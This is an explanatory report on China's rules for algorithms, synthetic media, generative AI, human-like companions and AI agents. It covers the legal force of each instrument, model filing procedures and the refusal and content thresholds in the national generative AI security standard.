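# China's algorithm and AI rules and how they shape its governance of autonomous agents

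## Who makes China's AI rules and what an agent is

China has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Since 2022 its regulators have governed AI through fairly narrow rules, each for one kind of service: feeds that rank and recommend content, synthetic images and voices, chatbots and other generative AI, and, since 2026, companions that imitate a human personality. Technical standards, policy documents and voluntary frameworks supplement these rules, but most carry no penalty of their own. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued the first national guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user rather than only producing answers as a chatbot does. Its title is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (hereafter the Agent Opinions).

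### The institutions

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council, the executive branch, oversees the ministries. It seldom writes detailed AI rules itself, but it sets the direction that ministries follow. The main text for agents is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council (2025) published on 26 August 2025 to push AI into industry, consumption, public services and government.

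The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and AI services. It is both a state agency and, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. This dual role gives it political reasons to care what AI systems tell the public, which helps explain why so many of the duties in China's AI rules concern content.

Two economic bodies issued the Agent Opinions together with the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications, software and manufacturing, and much of its influence over agents comes through standards. It brought together more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to draft standards for connecting agents to one another, according to *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (周, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC),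 the economic planning commission, houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Just over two weeks before the Agent Opinions appeared, that office blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a company known for a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

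Below the ministries, specialists do much of the drafting. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which the Standardization Administration formed, writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 works closely with the CAC, which guided its preparation of the latest version of the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework), according to the official announcement (网信中国, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so English versions of the same title may use either.

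The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT. It publishes reports, runs benchmarks, drafts standards with companies and organises industry pledges, but it cannot issue binding rules. Its ideas and vocabulary often appear in print before a ministry takes a position.

### Which instruments bind, and whom

A newcomer can't easily judge the legal force of a Chinese AI policy document from its title. The most useful guide is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), which sets out what kinds of document can create a penalty. A statute may create any kind, including warnings, fines, business closure and detention, and only a statute may restrict personal freedom. An administrative regulation, which the State Council issues, may create any of the others. Where a statute or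 administrative regulation already punishes some conduct, a ministry's rule may fill in the details within the same range. Where neither exists, the ministry may provide only for a warning, a notice of criticism or a limited fine. The State Council sets the ceiling on such fines, which it put at 100,000 yuan for most matters in 2021. Under Article 16, no other document may create an administrative penalty.

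**Statutes** bind everyone in their scope. None is mainly about AI, but the 2016 Cybersecurity Law and the two 2021 laws on data security and personal information apply to AI companies as they do to any others. The State Council called for faster work on AI legislation in its legislative plan for 2026, so a broader law may follow.

**Departmental rules** are regulations issued by one or more ministries, usually titled "provisions" or "measures". Ministries must follow the procedures in the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) when making them. The rules bind companies that offer the services they cover, and a breach can bring a penalty. China's main AI rules are departmental rules, so to impose anything heavier than a modest fine, the regulator normally has to find a violation of a statute as well.

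**Policy opinions** bind officials. The Chinese text of the AI Plus plan (国务院, 2025) is addressed to provincial governments and to the ministries and agencies of the State Council. It sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials have to work towards those figures, but companies are not legally required to install agents. The Agent Opinions are a document of the same type. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official described them as a concrete measure for carrying out the AI Plus plan. A company cannot be fined for disregarding the Agent Opinions alone, but they still matter to companies because the three bodies that issued them hold binding powers and state in them how they intend to use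 those powers.

**Mandatory standards** have less political weight than a State Council opinion but more legal force. Under the Standardization Law, they "must be implemented" (AppInChina's translation). They bind anyone who makes a product or provides a service within their scope, and a breach can bring penalties under that law and others. GB 45438-2025, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, is a mandatory standard.

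**Recommended standards** are voluntary. The state encourages companies to adopt them, but a company that declines faces no penalty unless it has promised compliance in a contract or a binding rule refers to the standard. Guiding technical documents are weaker still, and the press can mislead readers by calling them standards. In June 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) reported the publication of seven "national standards" for connecting agents. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) gives their series number as GB/Z 185-2026, and the "Z" marks them as guidance, which no developer has to follow. The approval notice in *新法规目录* (2026), Han Kun Law Offices' monthly list of new rules, also uses that category.

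Frameworks such as TC260's are not binding. In *China publishes the AI security governance framework*, the law firm Haynes Boone described the first version as "non-binding yet helpful guidance" for developers, providers and users. Companies still read such texts. The *Lexicon* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, groups standards and similar documents under "soft law" and observes that they help guide businesses while regulation is still changing.

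**Industry pledges** commit only the organisations that sign them, and the state cannot fine a signatory for breaking a pledge. On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline convention for agents, with eight commitments on matters such as trust, security and users' rights (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？*). The regulator can still punish a signatory if its conduct also violates a statute or a departmental rule.

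The table lists the main instruments in order. Most dates come from zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, but the date of the second Safety Framework comes from SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

| Issued | Instrument | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 (in force 1 March 2022) | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | Departmental rule |
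| 25 November 2022 (in force 10 January 2023) | Provisions on deep synthesis (synthetic media) | Departmental rule |
| 13 July 2023 (in force 15 August 2023) | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Departmental rule |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260 basic security requirements for generative AI services | Technical document, non-binding |
| 9 September 2024 | Safety Framework 1.0 | Framework, non-binding |
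| 28 February 2025 (in force 1 September 2025) | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content | Mandatory standard |
| 14 March 2025 (in force 1 September 2025) | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | Binding; penalties come from other laws |
| 26 August 2025 | State Council opinions on "AI Plus" | Policy opinion |
| 15 September 2025 | Safety Framework 2.0 | Framework, non-binding |
| 28 October 2025 (in force 1 January 2026) | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Statute |
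| 10 April 2026 | Interim Measures on human-like AI services | Departmental rule |
| 8 May 2026 | Agent Opinions | Policy opinion |
| 22 May 2026 | GB/Z 185-2026, agent interconnection | Guiding technical documents, voluntary |
| 14 September 2026 | Safety Framework 3.0 | Framework, non-binding |

### What counts as an agent

The Agent Opinions open by defining agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the official English rendering from Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

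The five abilities let an agent complete a task that a chatbot can only help with. If a traveller asks a chatbot which flights leave Beijing for Chengdu on Friday evening, it replies with a list, and the traveller then books and pays through an airline's app. An agent can also make the booking. It reads the traveller's calendar and the current fares (perception), recalls a preference for aisle seats (memory), picks a flight (decision-making), exchanges messages with the airline's booking system (interaction), and buys the ticket with a stored card (execution). The traveller can catch a chatbot's wrong departure time before paying, but an agent that makes the same mistake may buy a non-refundable ticket before the traveller notices.

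The Xinhua report *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* by 周, 王 and 李 (2026) cites Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who describes an agent as a closed loop in which a large language model works with a memory system, a planning ability and the means to call other software. In the report's example, a user tells a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant to book a car home for six o'clock. The assistant identifies the time and destination, calls a ride-hailing service, and selects the vehicle and route without the user opening an app. The report also cites survey data showing that 17.3 percent of Chinese companies had adopted agents at the end of 2024 and 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026.

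The CAC says that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. In the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260's experts describe AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". The earlier rules date from the first stage. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao finds that they concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

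The definition clearly covers the flight-booking agent, but many current products are borderline cases. The three agencies set no minimum degree of autonomy and do not explain whether a system needs all five abilities in full. A chatbot that searches the web and remembers past conversations, for example, already has some of them.

The Chinese term for an AI agent took several years to settle. DigiChina sorts the candidates into two families. One uses *daili*, "representative" or "proxy", which implies that the system acts on someone's behalf. The other uses *zhinengti*, roughly "intelligent entity", which stresses the system's own autonomy. In a 2023 report on governing large models, CAICT mentioned agents as part of a wider class of decision-making AI that needed regulation. Its June 2024 benchmarking report used terms from both families, sometimes adding the English "AGENT" for clarity.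 In a 2025 standard on agents in software engineering, CAICT preferred *zhineng daili*, "intelligent agent". As of October 2025, DigiChina still considered the definition unsettled.

By then, central policy had started to favour *zhinengti*. The State Council used the term in the AI Plus plan's adoption targets, and in 2026 it appeared for the first time in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities. The Agent Opinions then defined it, and official announcements of the interconnection documents repeated the definition in June. The older word is still used to explain *zhinengti*. In September, 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service, told its audience in *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026) that a *zhinengti* is also an "AI *daili*".

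The definition parallels this choice of word, since it lists what the system can do but doesn't mention the person it acts for. The Agent Opinions mention the user only later, where they set out which decisions an agent may make alone and which need the user's permission.

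## What the four binding regulations require

None of the four departmental rules mentions agents, but each can apply to one because it regulates something a service does, such as recommending products or imitating a voice, whatever kind of system does it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that the newest rule supplements the three older ones, so the provider of a single app may have to comply with all four.

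### Recommendation algorithms

The Provisions on algorithmic recommendation (the algorithm rule), in force since 1 March 2022, began as a response to news apps. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's apps, above all Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) attributes the rule to the party's concern that it was losing control over which news reached the public.

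Regulators also took up other grievances during the drafting. In 2020 a widely read magazine article described how delivery platforms' algorithms set routes and times that put couriers in danger. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes how the outcry led regulators to add protections for workers. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) dates the clauses on pricing and unfair competition to the 2021 crackdown on large technology platforms.

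The algorithmic recommendation provisions cover anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China. Article 2 lists algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, and dispatch work or make decisions (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, DigiChina's 2022 translation of the final text). News feeds, short video, search ranking and shopping recommendations are among the services covered, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2026).

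Several duties concern what the public sees. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" (Article 6) and have staff intervene manually so that home pages, trending searches and pop-up windows show suitable material (Article 11). They may not generate fake news (Article 13).

Article 17 requires providers to offer users an opt-out, either through recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or through a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can also select or delete the tags the system attaches to them, such as "new parent" or "likes camping". If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, the provider must give that person an explanation. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

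Article 20 requires platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay and set working time. It sets no numerical standards, such as how many minutes a courier must have to cover a given distance. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a consumer's tendencies or buying habits. A travel app would break it by charging a loyal customer more for a hotel room because her record shows she rarely compares prices.

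The algorithm rule sets penalties for violating only some of its articles. Under Article 31, regulators issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem, then impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the provider refuses or the circumstances are grave. These penalties apply only where statutes and administrative regulations set no penalty of their own. They cover the opt-out and the ban on encouraging addiction or overspending, but not the protections for workers or the ban on unfair pricing. Article 32 leaves those to other laws and rules, so a platform that sets impossible delivery times faces no fine under the algorithm rule itself.

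Regulators addressed pricing again in January 2026, when the State Administration for Market Regulation and the CAC released measures on online trading platforms (China Daily, *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*, 2026). The measures bar platforms from using data or algorithms to charge different prices for the same goods under similar conditions, according to Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*.

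The algorithm rule's most lasting addition was a registry in which providers file details of their algorithms. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", in DigiChina's translation of Article 24. Later rules use the same test, and Sheehan describes the registry as a reusable tool that made each of them easier to build. Article 23 also requires regulators to grade algorithms by criteria including the number of users and how far the algorithm interferes in what they do. The second criterion suits agents well, although the drafters were thinking of feeds and dispatch systems.

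### Synthetic media and labels

The Provisions on deep synthesis (the deep synthesis rule), in force since 10 January 2023, grew out of alarm over deepfakes, especially face-swap videos. Sheehan recounts that Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a milder term, which regulators then adopted. Article 23 of the final rule, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), also covers written text, question-and-answer dialogue, voices, music, images, other video and virtual scenes, so the rule already applied to chatbots when officials signed it, five days before the release of ChatGPT.

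The deep synthesis regulation places duties on companies that offer services for generating synthetic content and on their "technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology. If an audiobook app buys its synthetic voices from another company, both companies have duties. Users have duties too, including not making or spreading fake news.

Article 9 requires the service provider to verify each user's real identity through a mobile number, an identity card, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. Unverified users may not use the service to publish. Article 10 requires the provider to review user inputs and the system's outputs, by machine or by hand. If the provider finds illegal material, it must keep records, report it, and act against the user, up to closing the account.

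A provider that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person concerned and to get that person's separate consent (Article 14). The article does not require the provider to check that the user got consent. Tools that generate or edit faces or voices also need a security assessment (Article 15).

The rule requires two kinds of label. Article 16 requires a technical mark on all content that users generate or edit, in a form that doesn't interfere with their use of it. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. This second requirement covers services that provide chat or writing simulating a person, imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove or hide either kind of label (Article 18).

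These provisions did not specify what a label should look like or what a social media platform should do when someone uploads unlabelled material. Meanwhile, cloned voices had become a nuisance even to powerful people. People used an imitation of the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, in videos to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and to hurl vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

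The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, specify the form of visible and hidden labels. The visible label can be a line at the start, middle or end of a text, a spoken notice or a pattern of sounds in an audio clip, or a notice on the opening screen of a video (Article 4). The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the file, and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content (Article 5).

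Platforms then have to check uploads, and Article 6 sets out three cases:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it does not, but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
- If neither is true but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

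The fallback cases are needed because metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot of a labelled image creates a new file without the original's metadata. Digital watermarks embedded in the content would survive better, but Article 5 only encourages them. Users can also ask for a copy without a visible label. Under Article 9, the provider may agree if its service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The mandatory standard that accompanies the measures also covers companies that offer content generation to the public through a programming interface, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

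Neither the deep synthesis rule (Article 22) nor the labelling measures (Article 13) creates a fine. Both refer regulators to other legislation. Under Article 21 of the deep synthesis rule, regulators who find a larger security risk can demand that a provider suspend new registrations or the service. The rule also widened the registry. Under Article 19, as translated in the legal database CYRILLA, technical supporters as well as providers follow the filing procedure in the algorithm rule.

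### Generative AI

ChatGPT's success persuaded CAC officials that the deep synthesis rule was not enough. Regulators had designed that rule with deepfakes in mind, as Sheehan observes, and it contained little about how companies train large models. The Interim Measures on generative AI services (the generative AI rule), issued by seven agencies, followed on 15 August 2023. According to the official Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the rule was a response to problems of false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias.

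Under the rule, a provider is anyone, foreign or domestic, who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service fails to comply, Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking access.

Article 7 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) governs training. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Because this is a duty to make an effort, a single false document in a training set does not by itself break the rule. For data labelled by hand, Article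 8 requires providers to give labellers clear instructions and training, and to spot-check their work.

For outputs, Article 4 first requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent material that, among other things, incites subversion or separatism. It also requires measures against discrimination and measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of the content. Unlike a social media company, a chatbot company cannot point to a user who wrote the offending content.

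When a service produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it, and correct the model through measures such as further training. Deleting an illegal answer is therefore not enough if the model would give it again. If users break the law with the service, the provider must restrict or suspend them and report the violation.

The rule sets no fine of its own. Under Article 21, regulators apply the penalties in the statutes on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, the authorities may warn or publicly criticise the provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

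The main new power that the Interim Measures for generative AI services gave regulators was access to the model behind a service. During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works (Article 19). Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. The CAC used this requirement as the basis for model filing, a procedure that models go through before public release.

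### What the generative AI rule leaves out

Under the final paragraph of Article 2, the rule does not apply when industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies research, develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The list of organisations ends with "etc.", so others may qualify.

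Whether the rule applies depends much more on who the service is for than on what kind of organisation runs it. A hospital whose doctors draft notes with an in-house model is outside the rule. So is a company that trains a new model and tests it only among its own staff, however capable the model is, because Article 2 contains no threshold for computing power or dangerous abilities. The exclusion fits the rule's aim as described by Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, who say it targets the risks of public-facing services, particularly risks to the safety and security of content.

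The rule still applies to a company that offers its model only through a programming interface, because Article 22 expressly counts such companies as providers. But the rule does not define "the public", so the text leaves unclear whether it covers a service sold only to a few corporate clients. A lab that intends to release its model later has reason to follow Article 7 from the start, since it can't easily change the training data afterwards.

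The exclusion applies only to this rule, so a company that trains an internal model on customer records must still obey the Personal Information Protection Law. The algorithm and deep synthesis rules have no equivalent exclusion, but purely internal tools would seldom count as the "internet information services" they regulate. The 2026 rule on human-like services also refers to the public, and Latham & Watkins expects that it would likely not cover internal use and research.

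### Human-like interaction services

Content rules barely addressed the risk that a lonely user becomes unable to stop talking to an AI companion, which can happen even if the chatbot produces nothing illegal. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence and information security among the risks that grew with these services. Five agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services (the human-like rule) on 10 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 15 July.

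The rule applies only to services that imitate a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide *continuous emotional interaction* to the public in mainland China (Article 2, in the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, 2026). Customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research fall outside it if they involve no such interaction. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the central concepts need better definition and that the rule should distinguish companies that serve users directly from those further up the supply chain.

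Providers may not flatter users to the point of causing emotional dependence and damage to their real relationships, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests (Article 8). They also may not design their products with the goal of replacing human contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction (Article 10). A design goal would be hard to prove from conversations alone, so internal documents and product targets could matter more to an investigator than any one reply.

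The rule then turns to particular moments in use:

- **Identity.** Providers must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, and repeat this prominently if the user shows signs of excessive dependence (Article 18).
- **Time.** After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time. This applies to everyone, dependent or not (Article 18).
- **Exit.** When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly. A companion that answers "please stay a little longer" and continues the conversation would break Article 19.
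- **Crisis.** If a user clearly signals self-harm or suicide, or faces or has suffered a major loss of property, the provider must intervene with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).

The strictest provisions concern children. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other simulated intimate relationships. For other human-like services, children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and move them to a special mode or apply other prescribed measures. In that mode, parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending (Article 14). 董 and 汪 criticise how the rule identifies vulnerable people and would add mental condition as a factor, since an adult in distress may need as much protection as a teenager.

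Under Article 22, a provider must assess a service's safety and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office at set points, including when it launches the service, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These are the first user thresholds in any of the four rules, and they are much easier to apply than the public-opinion trigger. Small services aren't exempt, because launch alone requires an assessment. The thresholds add another assessment once a service has a large audience, when regulators want to know how long people use it, how old they are and how the company handles emergencies (Article 23).

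The penalties are also more specific. Where other legislation sets no penalty, regulators can begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A violation that endangers life or health and causes actual harm carries a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (Article 30). The 200,000 yuan maximum is twice the ceiling that the State Council set for ministries' own fines in most matters, but it is small for a large technology company, which an order to stop the service would probably hurt more.

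Article 6 still encourages the use of AI companions in childcare, elder care and cultural projects. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) reads the rule as a sign of encouragement within defined limits.

### One purchase under all four rules

Suppose a company offers the public a shopping assistant. A user asks it for a rice cooker under 400 yuan. The assistant searches several shops, ranks the results, writes a comparison and reads it aloud in a voice that sounds human. The user says "get the second one", and the assistant pays with a stored card.

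| Act | Algorithm rule | Deep synthesis rule | Generative AI rule | Human-like rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the cookers | Yes: disclosure, opt-out, fair pricing | No | Only the text that presents the ranking | Only if the assistant is also a companion |
| Writes the comparison | Partly: generative algorithms are in scope | Yes: identity checks, content review, labels | Yes: training data and output duties | Only if the assistant is also a companion |
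| Speaks in a human voice | Partly: generative algorithms are in scope | Yes: label, security assessment | Yes: audio is generated content | A human voice alone is not enough |
| Pays | Indirectly: overspending and pricing | No | No clear basis | Indirectly, and only for a companion |

If the user opts out of recommendations based on her personal characteristics, the assistant should no longer use her past purchases to rank the cookers. This may make the product noticeably worse, because memory is one of the abilities that define an agent. The algorithm rule offers her little protection if the company favours shops that pay it a commission. Article 14 forbids manipulating search rankings, but it ties the ban to influencing public opinion or evading supervision, and a paid placement for a rice cooker doesn't fit either purpose well.

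The written comparison creates the most duties for the company, which is responsible for it as the producer. If the assistant invents a safety certificate for the cooker, a regulator can ask what the company did under Article 4 of the generative AI rule to make the assistant's answers reliable. The spoken version needs a notice, either in the audio or on the screen, that the voice is artificial. If the company lets users give the assistant a relative's voice, it must also prompt them to get that relative's consent.

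The human-like rule doesn't cover the assistant while it only helps with shopping. The rule applies if the company gives the assistant a personality and has it chat with the user every evening, remember her troubles and comfort her. The assistant then must not exploit her attachment to sell her things she doesn't need, and it must offer help if she is about to suffer a major loss of property.

None of the four regulations requires the assistant to ask for confirmation before it pays, and none sets a spending limit. They also don't give the user a way to reverse the order or establish who bears the loss if the assistant buys the wrong model. The nearest provisions, on excessive spending, unfair pricing and manipulation, govern how a company persuades and charges its customers, so an assistant that buys the wrong item by mistake does not break them.

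The gap follows from the scope clauses. The algorithm rule covers technology used "to provide information to users", and the generative AI rule covers the generation of content. An instruction to a bank is ordinarily neither, although a regulator might try to stretch "other content" to include it. Article 31 of the human-like rule explicitly leaves financial services to their own regulators, whose requirements apply alongside it. So the CAC has grounds under the AI rules to question the company if the assistant misstates the size of the rice cooker, but a user whose assistant orders ten cookers instead of one has to look for a remedy in contract, consumer and payment law.

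## How filing, testing and ethics review work before release

Before a company releases a product such as the shopping assistant to the public, it must work out which official registers the product belongs in. Algorithm filing covers recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms, and model filing covers generative AI models. Application registration is a lighter procedure for products that run on an already filed model. Ethics review, which ten government departments introduced in April 2026, takes place earlier, while the system is still a research project.

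### The public-opinion trigger

All three procedures depend on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", a test from the algorithm rule. Recommendation and deep synthesis services that meet it need both a security assessment and a filing, according to Han Kun Law Offices. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), applies the same test to model filing and application registration for generative AI.

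The algorithm rule uses the phrase without defining it. A 2018 regulation on security assessments comes closest to a definition. It lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs, then adds any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities. The list is so broad that the provider of a public chatbot can't safely assume its service isn't covered, and the test has no minimum number of users.

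### From application to filing number

**Algorithm filing** is mostly paperwork. Under Article 24 of the algorithm rule, the provider submits online its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The filing is due within ten working days of the start of the service, so a news feed can lawfully be online before its filing is complete. If the documents are in order, the national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry (Article 25). Neither article requires the government to test the algorithm before issuing the number. The provider must then display the number with a link to the public entry, and report any change in the filed information within ten working days.

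**Model filing** is more demanding. The generative AI rule sets no list of required documents and no deadline for it. The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing at national level. Beijing's office has a telephone line for advice and applications, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). City officials said in February that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still a long wait for a company that releases a new model every few months.

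The national standard for generative AI security, GB/T 45654-2025, is the best guide to what an applicant has to prepare. TC260 drew it up partly to support filing. An assessor who follows it will look for records of where the training data came from, rules for data labelers, a keyword library, banks of test questions, the user agreement and the results of the company's own tests. The standard applies to providers, but regulators and outside testing bodies can also use it as a reference, so either can repeat the company's tests.

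**Application registration** is for products that directly call a filed model, through a programming interface or otherwise. The local cyberspace office handles it without a national filing. If the shopping assistant runs on another company's filed model, it would probably register this way. A company that retrains the model on its own data is doing more than calling it, and would be wise to ask the local office whether it needs its own filing.

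The CAC publishes the results in batches. Once a product is online, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. A filing can be tied to particular devices. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

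By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services, about a quarter of them in Beijing, had completed model filing, and 955 applications had completed registration. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, while filings grew by two thirds. New registrations rose from 133 in July–August to 224 in September–October, while new filings rose only from 124 to 133; the July–August figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). A growing share of the products that reach the public depends on a test that another company's model passed.

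### What the national standard tests

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document TC260 published in February 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a company that needs a filing has little reason to ignore it. Companies that have to file models helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The figures below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

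The standard sorts the risks of training data and generated content into 31 types in five groups. A company's test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, cover every type of risk, and include every language and medium the service offers.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting violence or pornography | 50 |
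| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or automatic control | 20 |

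These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, that covers the 17 types of risk in the first two groups.

The checks start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, the company checks a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" content. It must check the data again after collection and then filter all of it. In the reference method, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items of each medium and checks them by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of the items checked must be acceptable.

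To test the model's answers, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions for a manual check and at least 1,000 for an automated one. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines an answer as the model's direct output before any further processing, so a company can't reach 90 percent by placing a keyword filter between the model and the user.

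The standard tests refusals separately because a model that refused every awkward question would do well on that measure. One bank of at least 500 questions contains requests that the model should refuse. Another bank of at least 500 contains legitimate questions, including ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the improper requests and no more than 5 percent of the legitimate questions.

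Here is how an invented model might fare with the smallest permitted samples:

| Check | Sample | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, manual check | 1,000 | At least 900 clean | 923 (92.3%), pass |
| Answers, automated check | 1,000 | At least 900 clean | 911 (91.1%), pass |
| Requests it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 291 (97%), pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 21 (7%), fail |

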